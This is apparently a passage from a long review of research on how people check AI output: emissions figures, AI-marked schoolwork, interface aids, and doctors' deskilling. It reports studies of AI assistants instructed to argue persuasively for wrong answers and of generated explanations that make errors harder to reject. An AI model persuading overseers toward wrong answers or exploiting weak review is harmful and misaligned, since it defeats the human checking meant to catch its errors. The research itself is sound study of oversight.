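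Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed teams and found that those that used AI and worked in small batches tended to report better product performance. This offers some further support for small changes, but it is a correlation, and well-run teams may both work in small batches and build better products. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Smaller changes are easier to read, but these studies did not measure whether reviewers catch a larger share of the defects in them.

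### Writing the tests first

There is better evidence for writing tests before the code, though it comes from AI models, not people. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written and asked the same models to write tests. The researchers chose faults that were hard to expose. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of these faults, while tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14%.

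The models seem to have relied on the code to decide what the right answer was. In the billing task, a model that has just written code ignoring refunds might write a test that expects $50 after a full refund, which the faulty code would pass. A model that sees only the requirement is more likely to expect zero. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code. But even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, and the researchers mostly used smaller models than the leading ones.

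Telling an agent to write tests first may not help. *TDAD* (2026) found that an agent given this instruction, but not told which existing tests to check, broke working features more often than an agent without the instruction. Unlike in the previous experiment, the agent wrote both the tests and the code in one job, so the tests were not an independent check.

Programmers rely heavily on tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A reviewer could instead write down one or two expected results before opening the agent's code, for example that a $50 charge and a $50 refund must leave a total of zero. Similarly, a doctor could note the main concern in a patient's message before seeing the drafted reply. Writing down expected results would take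 a few minutes per change, but none of these studies tested whether it helps programmers catch more silent defects.

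## Checking AI-extracted figures and AI-marked schoolwork

To find a silent defect, a programmer has to think of a case that exposes it. In two large experiments, one on company data and one on school marks, the evidence against the AI's answer was on the same screen as the answer. People still accepted many errors, so the researchers could study what makes someone reject an answer when they already have what they need to check it.

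### Ten tables of emissions figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a report and one figure to mark as correct or incorrect. On one screen, the AI's figure for a company's indirect emissions in 2020 was 533 tonnes. The table gave 869 for 2019 and 533 for 2020, so the worker had to find the right row and column. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and based the errors on mistakes that language models had made with such reports.

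Every participant checked ten tables. The researchers randomly varied three conditions and measured performance on the last seven, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right.

| What varied | Effect |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a figure had to type the correct one | Those who had to type it rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right |
| Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
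| Whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful effect |

Three wrong figures in a row did not make people more watchful, perhaps because those who missed them had no reason to be suspicious. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so a larger one might have worked. But Beck and colleagues suspect that people were already trying hard and that the task's difficulty held them back.

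The kind of error mattered much more than any of these conditions. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when the figure was in the table but broke a rule about which figures count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The letter's "28 days" is an error of this last kind, a real figure from the right document that does not apply to this case. The study used only ten tables, so these percentages may partly reflect the particular tables.

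### Why typing the correct value let more errors through

In the version that asked for a correction, accepting a figure took one click, while rejecting it meant finding the right figure and typing it in. Someone with a slight doubt could avoid that work by clicking "Correct". Beck and colleagues had predicted this from research on surveys, where people learn which answers lead to follow-up questions and start avoiding those answers. Some people may also have suspected that a figure was wrong without being able to work out the right one.

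The extra step also prevented false corrections. People who had to type the right figure handled 68% of the tables correctly, compared with 66% of those who did not, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Let m be the increase in the share of wrong figures that people accepted, and f the decrease in the share of right figures that they rejected. With four wrong figures and three right ones:

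Change in accuracy = (3f − 4m) / 7

If people accepted 3 percentage points more of the wrong figures and accuracy still rose by 2 points, they must have rejected nearly 9 points fewer of the right ones. They wanted more evidence before they rejected anything, which resembles the baggage screener's threshold. Looking for the correct figure may also have shown some of them that the AI was right.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a dataset of emissions, changing a correct figure does about as much harm as leaving a wrong one. In the tenant's letter, overlooking the carbon monoxide alarm is far worse than querying a sound sentence, so an extra step that discourages queries would not be worthwhile.

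Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's figures and another correct the ones the first group rejects. The first group would then not make extra work for itself by rejecting a figure.

### Two review screens

Suppose the housing association is choosing between two screens for its repairs officer. On the first, a green button approves and sends the letter. To reject it, the officer has to choose a reason from a menu, look up the right deadline and rewrite the sentence. Approving takes two seconds and rejecting takes three minutes, so an officer who is unsure whether "28 days" is right saves almost three minutes by approving the letter anyway.

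The second screen highlights "28 days". The officer has to open the agreement and enter the number of the clause that sets this deadline before choosing "right" or "wrong". A letter marked "wrong" goes to a colleague for redrafting. Either answer takes about a minute, so approving a doubtful deadline no longer saves time.

The association could also equalize the effort by making both choices a single click, but an experiment on students' writing suggests this does little. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented references. Some students could accept all eight at once, others had to accept or reject each one, and a third group also had to write a reason for every decision.

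| | Could accept all at once | Decided one by one | Decided and gave reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who accepted all eight | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | not measured | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | not measured | 81% | 86% |

When students had to decide on each suggestion separately, accepting was as easy as rejecting, yet about as many students accepted everything as when they could accept all the suggestions in one step. Requiring reasons led students to reject more of the flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones. In the emissions study, only rejecting took extra work, and people rejected less, whether the AI was right or wrong. No group of students had to justify only their rejections, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of making the effort equal.

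Among students who did not accept everything, having to give reasons raised the median time for all eight decisions from about two minutes to five. Many of the reasons were thin, such as "worth adding", and some students pasted the same phrase for every flawed suggestion. An officer who had to justify forty letters a day would probably start using stock phrases too. Asking for a clause number is better than asking for a free-text reason because the officer has to open the agreement to find the number, at least until they have memorised the common ones.

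### Teachers and deliberately wrong marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a mark differently when they think it came from an AI. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. Half were told that a colleague had given the mark and half that an AI system had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. In the harsh version four were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers calculated:

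Grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

| | Average gap, mark from a colleague | Average gap, mark from an AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient mark | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The researchers' headline figure of 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. A student whose harsh mark came from an AI therefore lost 0.20 to 0.30 points out of ten on top of the larger loss that teachers left uncorrected whoever gave the mark. For lenient marks, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

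The teachers only had to count the right answers, so the extra gap probably reflects reluctance to overrule the AI more than failure to notice the mistake. Real marking is harder, and Goulas and colleagues think uncertainty and fatigue could lead teachers either to rely on the AI more or to trust their own judgment instead.

After marking, the teachers rated the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions, and how well they understood its reasoning. For harsh marks, the researchers attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares total more than 100% because the two perceptions overlap. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". For lenient marks, teachers gave the AI lower ratings than a colleague on all five measures, and lower ratings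 went with larger corrections.

This explanation is less certain than the main result because teachers gave the ratings after marking and may have been justifying what they had just done. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when the mark was harsh, though by a smaller margin than when it was lenient. If so, a higher opinion of the AI cannot be the reason they deferred to it more.

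### What a checker's attitude changes

The emissions study has better evidence on attitudes because it measured them in advance. Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people about AI and automation, then invited them a week later to what looked like an unrelated task. 1,230 of them took part, and the researchers recruited the other participants separately. People with a less favorable view of AI rejected more of its figures. They made more false corrections but caught more errors, and were more accurate overall. This held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Their performance could not have influenced answers given a week earlier, although some other trait, such as a generally critical temperament, might explain both.

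The teachers' results partly agree. Those who rated themselves as good with technology left a larger gap when a harsh mark was labelled as coming from an AI, while the label made no clear difference to the others. But as a group, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI mark schoolwork, averaging −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. The radiologists who rated advice as poorer when it carried an AI label still followed it, and these teachers seem to have been similar. A person's general opinion of AI may be a poor predictor of whether they will overrule a particular answer.

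Both experiments rewarded suspicion, because four of the seven emissions figures were wrong and so was every mark the teachers saw. They therefore don't show that organizations should recruit skeptics. If a system is right 98% of the time, a checker who readily rejects its output will mostly reject good work. Beck and colleagues recommend using a varied group of checkers instead. Goulas and colleagues registered a separate experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which they planned to vary whether the AI's mark was accurate and to include teachers who saw no AI mark. That design would show whether teachers who resist bad marks also reject good ones.

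### Labeling work as AI-made

The Greek experiment is evidence against assuming that an "AI-generated" label makes people check more carefully. The label made no clear difference to how well participants corrected lenient marks, and it made them worse at correcting harsh ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label can lower British adults' opinion of an article, but people can think less of a text without finding its mistakes.

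Studies of programmers give mixed results on whether knowing that code is AI-generated changes how they review it. In a laboratory study described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 28 developers searched and verified more when they knew that code was machine-generated, and they repaired it better. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment with 385 developers in which labeling a change as human-made or AI-made had no detectable effect on whether they accepted it, though more complex code made them accept more incorrect changes. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) likewise found that disclosing AI use did not bias reviews, but the author's stated seniority did.

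Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labeled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements did not show that they read them more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure whether participants found more defects. The label also displayed the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against. The instruction may be more useful than the warning, because it gives reviewers something to compare with the code.

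A label also loses its value when almost everything carries it, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns. The repairs officer already knows that an AI wrote every draft in the queue, so the label would not help them choose which letter to read closely.

### Polished drafts and an "Early Draft" label

The workplace software company Atlassian tested a label about how finished a document is. In its study, *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, 903 office workers reviewed a proposal for a self-help website meant to reduce requests to an IT department. The proposal had two basic flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of IT requests. Reviewers saw rough notes, an AI-polished version, or the polished version marked "Early Draft" with a request for feedback.

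Polishing the document made reviewers 22% less likely to notice the missing plan and 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure of success, although they spent 62% more time on it. The extra time did not mean better checking, just as it had not when programmers looked longer at labeled code.

With the "Early Draft" label, the share of reviewers who thought the document was nearly final fell from 37% to 21%, and reviewers became as willing to criticize it as those who saw the rough notes. Atlassian says the label almost entirely removes the effect of polish, but its published figures cover reviewers' impressions and willingness to comment, not how many of them found the flaws. The request for feedback may have had more effect than the label.

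How polished the work was made little difference to managers or to people over 45. The emissions study also found that people aged 35 and over accepted fewer errors than younger people. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect only on those under 51. Experience may explain part of these differences, but the label's effect on teachers did not depend on how long they had taught.

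## Interface aids for people checking AI answers

Atlassian's "Early Draft" label made people more willing to criticize a document but didn't help them find its flaws. Other aids are meant to help people check the work, for instance by offering alternative answers, explaining the AI's reasoning or highlighting doubtful passages. Designers usually judge these aids by whether people give more correct answers with them. But a checker's job is to catch the AI's errors, and people can get more answers right overall while catching fewer of those errors.

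### A choice of answers and a divided task

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled AI oversight tasks, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of AI assistance and three with another. The researchers used the most common answer in each group of three as the group's answer.

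In one kind of assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three candidate answers for people to choose from, with a short reason for each. The software removed duplicates, shuffled the rest and hid the model's confidence in them, so that people couldn't simply pick the one it was most confident in. For the tenant's letter, the screen might list "28 days", "three days" and "no fixed deadline".

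The other kind divided the task into smaller questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote these questions and answered each one several times, and the software used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. The software filled in high-confidence answers, which people could change, and left the others blank for them to complete. The model then either divided the unresolved questions further or combined everything into a final response for the person to review.

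The software left blanks to direct people's effort to the parts where the model was unsure, but people often had little to do. On questions about different cultures, the software filled in 96% of the smaller questions, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks.

### Why the average barely moved

Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet alone was right on 65.3%. They made different mistakes. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have been right on:

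65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

To see what the assistance changed, let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of questions people get right when the AI is right, and w the share they get right when it is wrong. Then:

People's accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

| | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right when Sonnet was right (r) | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Right when Sonnet was wrong (w) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
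| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Right if someone always chose correctly between people and Sonnet | 78.0% | 72.4% |

Out of 1,000 questions, people with candidate answers answered about 48 more correctly when Sonnet was right and 56 fewer correctly when it was wrong. These changes nearly cancel out, so overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point even though people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

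Dividing the task had a similar effect. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong, although overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%.

The average becomes even more misleading as the AI improves. Suppose r and w stayed the same but the AI was right 98% of the time. People's accuracy would rise from 75.5% without candidate answers to 82.3% with them, and a manager might call the aid a success even though the AI alone would do much better than either group. In the Vaccaro meta-analysis, adding people to a more accurate AI likewise made results worse. The main reason to keep the people would be to catch errors in the 2% of answers the AI gets wrong, and the aid would have cut the share they catch by almost half.

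Corrections help only if someone can tell when to prefer the human answer. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between people and AI, mostly based on how confident each was, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pair. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people or the AI alone. Much of the 12.7% therefore cannot be achieved for now. But where the reviewer has the final say, as the repairs officer does, every AI error the reviewer accepts stays in the final work.

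### How assisted people reached the wrong answer

In one of the deception questions, a chatbot told a user that eating disorders were "statistically less likely" in their demographic, which presumes that the user is male. When asked about the user's gender, it said it had no information. All three people without help correctly called this deceptive. The candidate list included that reading, but it also included the reading that the chatbot was truthfully admitting what it didn't know. Two of the three people who saw the list chose the second reading, although the conversation contradicted it.

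This was common on some datasets. On deception questions where Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. Since people didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred, either its written reasons persuaded them or they independently found the same wrong answer attractive.

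The divided tasks could also steer people. Gemini split a question about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred into which reply showed more empathy and which was better overall, and filled in "Option B" for both. These smaller questions looked like careful analysis but mostly repeated the model's opinion. All three people who saw them chose B, while the three without help had all chosen A, the reply the user preferred.

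These comparisons do not prove that the aids caused the losses, because the researchers collected the three sets of answers in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that people were assigned to them at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people answered the household robot questions without help, compared with 43 who had the divided task.

The researchers also chose questions that were hard for AI models, discarding tasks on which a test model scored 70% or more. Sonnet's 65.3% therefore can't be used to estimate how often it is wrong in ordinary use.

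The effects varied greatly between tasks. Both aids raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. People without help may have looked those facts up online, while people given candidate answers may have thought they didn't need to, but the researchers don't know who used the internet.

### Explanations and the radiologists

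Candidate answers came with reasons because designers have long hoped explanations would help people judge an AI's advice. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) and found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Language models have since made explanations longer and more fluent, and recent studies of these explanations seem to conflict.

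In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and scans.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
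|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its step-by-step reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. The last column therefore gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize GPT-4's errors. Radiologists did accept more of the correct diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, 91–94% compared with 81–90%.

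Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also improved its answers. It got one more of the 20 cases right, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 percentage points by which the group shown the reasoning beat the group shown the plain diagnosis. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But when they looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison excluded some of the cases where AI help mattered most, so it may have missed a real benefit.

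The list of five diagnoses did badly in much the same way as the candidate answers in Shi and colleagues' study. A list may seem complete and lead people to choose among the options instead of asking whether something is missing. Shi and colleagues shuffled the options and people still missed the right one, so changing the order is probably not enough.

### Explanations of skin lesions

The skin-lesion study's results were less favorable to explanations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether pictures showed harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 pictures, and the AI was right about ten of them. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026.

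| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right, in points | Change when it was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best average of the four kinds of AI help in the study, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong:

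(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

If these effects held at other levels of accuracy, people would do better with the explanation than with the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A persuasive aid can therefore help someone with no better source of advice, but it is bad for a supervisor because it makes the AI's errors harder to reject.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming the skin disease. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without explanations, and the researchers describe them as resilient. But without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

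A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. The students were more likely than the experts to be right only on cases where the AI was right. But this comparison still partly measures knowledge rather than independence from the AI, since people have to recognize the disease to be right when the AI is wrong.

In the radiology study, GPT-4 gave its diagnosis and reasoning in the same response. In the skin study, one model made the prediction and a second model then wrote an explanation for it, so the explanation supported the prediction even when the prediction was wrong. When the first model labeled a harmless mole as melanoma, the second wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half".

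Anyone can compare that statement with the picture, but an untrained person can't judge how much asymmetry is suspicious. Xu told Columbia DBMI that for less experienced users, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". A vague explanation contains little that a reader could find false. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

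### Assistants that are always wrong

People might learn to discount an assistant's explanations after seeing it fail repeatedly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then each discussed five of them with an AI system that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the system always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others.

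In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

| Students who switched to the wrong answer | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
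| Never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers followed a reliable assistant much more often than an unreliable one. Without that feedback, 48% of students gave up a confident, correct answer on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong every time, compared with 38% for the reliable assistant. That gap could be due to chance, so the assistant's record seems to have made no difference.

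The conversation itself was persuasive. Among students who only got a message naming the supposedly correct answer, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Students who had a conversation were more likely to end up wrong, even though they had more text to inspect for mistakes.

These assistants were told to persuade and allowed to make false statements, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary drafting software. But most people who check AI work are like the students who got no feedback. The repairs officer rarely learns that an approved letter was wrong, and may keep trusting a bad drafting system for months. Feedback also made students more willing to follow a wrong answer from an assistant that had been right before, so each answer still needs checking even when the assistant has a good record.

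### Answering before seeing the AI

An interface can hide the AI's argument until people have thought about the question. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that force people to think, for instance by making them decide before the AI's suggestion appears. According to *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), people in that study relied less on wrong advice but liked these designs less than interfaces that required less effort. An employer who chooses software by user satisfaction may therefore reject the version that leads to better checking.

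Later evidence for having people answer before they see the AI's answer is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Xu and colleagues had half their participants diagnose each picture before seeing the AI's answer, while the other half saw the AI's answer first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. People who saw the AI's answer first tended to defer to it more, and the increase was largest, at 19 points, among physicians who received written explanations. But each physician group had only about 19 members, and the increase among people without training was not statistically significant.

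Spitzer and colleagues cite conflicting research, in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy but suggestions made little difference once the doctors had formed a view. People may tend to keep their first answer, which would protect them from later bad advice but also make good advice less useful. If so, answering before seeing the advice is most worthwhile when the checker knows the subject well and a missed error would be serious.

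Requiring people to approve an AI's work does not ensure that they check it. Islam and colleagues built a tool for writing literature reviews that stopped at several points for the user's approval. After using it for about 15 minutes, 35% of 63 users still reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. The survey measured their attitudes, not what they did at the checkpoints.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

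Highlighting seems to suit long drafts, because it can direct the checker to a few sentences. One common method uses the probability that the model assigned to each piece of a word as it wrote. For a word made of n pieces with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

Uncertainty = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a word has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 1 − √0.36 = 0.4. The software shades the word more darkly as this number rises.

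Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared this with two coarser displays and with no display at all. They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them AI answers, half of which were wrong. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. A diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps partly because the questions were so hard.

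People may have treated the display as if someone had already checked the text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of each passage, warns that readers may assume unmarked text has been verified. It adds that methods based on consistency miss confident errors, where the model makes the same false statement every time. A drafting program might assign a high probability to "28 days" because the agreement contains that figure. The program would then highlight neither that passage nor the missing alarm.

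Shi and colleagues found 39 cases in their household robot questions where people correctly refused an unsafe instruction but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. A display of Sonnet's uncertainty would have marked these answers as safe to accept, and the Lahore team's traffic light carries the same risk.

Highlighting doubtful passages may work better when it comes with material for checking them. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) linked each doubtful passage to relevant context and possible responses. The 18 participants checked text more efficiently with this system than with plain confidence cues. The study was small, and faster checking is useful only if people still find the errors.

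### Aids that can expose an error

Several of the aids that misled people were text that the AI could produce just as easily for a wrong answer. A useful aid gives the checker something that would look different if the answer were wrong. For example, the full clause on repair deadlines lets the officer see the separate rule for heating. The sentence "the agreement allows 28 days for repairs" doesn't help the officer check the answer, because the program would write it whether or not the boiler was an exception.

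Checking the evidence must also take less effort than doing the original task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Following a proposed path to see whether it hits a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. Checking an explanation of a diagnosis often doesn't save effort in this way. If checking takes too long, people may avoid it, as the data checkers did when rejecting a figure meant typing the correct one.

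The interface can also leave out the AI's conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. People then have no AI answer to defer to but still get help with searching. But the AI still selects what they see. If it quotes only the general repairs clause, the officer will see a genuine quotation that supports the wrong deadline. Showing the whole section of the agreement beside the tenant's full email would be safer.

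An organization can test whether an aid supplies evidence or mainly persuades by randomly assigning checkers to work with or without it on drafts with known errors. An aid that persuades will make checkers accept more drafts, both right and wrong, while one that helps them check should let them catch more errors without making more false corrections. The test should include errors that the AI makes confidently and omissions, because a display of the AI's doubts is least likely to reveal them.

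## Endoscopists, junior programmers and the skill needed to check AI work

A screen that shows the repairs officer the whole tenancy agreement is useful only if the officer knows what to look for in it. Radiologists and programmers who knew their subject well caught more of an AI's errors, so it matters what happens to that knowledge when the AI does most of the work. An experienced officer who stops writing letters may lose a skill, while a new officer who has only approved drafts may never acquire it. Researchers have looked for the first problem mainly among doctors, and for the second among programmers and students.

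### Detection rates at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

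Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that began using AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The clinics were part of a larger trial in which the examination date determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations from the three months after, both sets done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed the examinations in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

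Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. If so, the doctors' habits changed more than their knowledge, since a doctor with decades of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. A changed habit may also be easier to reverse than lost knowledge.

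### What else changed that winter

The same doctors worked in both periods, but their patients differed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on 1 January 2022, weeks after the software arrived. This let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop. However, the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, or how long the endoscopists had spent inspecting each bowel. Shorter inspections could have lowered the rate without any loss of skill.

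The clinic that started with the highest rate (39.7%) had the largest drop, at 12.1 points. The researchers acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to fall back toward the average anyway.

Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. A randomized trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors' own searching had become so much worse that the software only partly made up for it, or something else lowered detection that winter, both with and without AI. The study included no clinics that had not introduced the software, so there is no way to tell from it whether rates fell there too.

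If the loss is real, it also affects how to read trials of the software. The 25.3% achieved with AI looks like a gain of almost three points over the 22.4% that the same doctors achieved without it in the same months, but it is about three points below their earlier 28.4%.

Sánchez counts the Polish result among single or weakly designed studies that do not establish how large or lasting such effects are. Budzyń and two coauthors, replying to letters about the study, similarly said that they had meant it to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs trials.

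### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, a measure that needs no laboratory results.

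| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods, but the uncertainty in each estimate still allows a drop of about five points. The inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice by the last period, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

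Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's researchers, suggest that both results could be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital if its software suddenly failed.

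A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single Japanese center found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software. Three more years of practice may also explain the improvement.

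*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the researchers had matched patients on their characteristics instead of assigning them at random, so those examined without AI may already have been more likely to have cancer.

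These studies give little evidence that experienced doctors permanently lose the ability to find adenomas. They provide less evidence about doctors who are still learning.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Researchers can test learning more directly by choosing something nobody in the experiment knows and randomly deciding who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this by having 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. More than half of them had been coding for at least seven years, so most were experienced programmers who were new to Trio.

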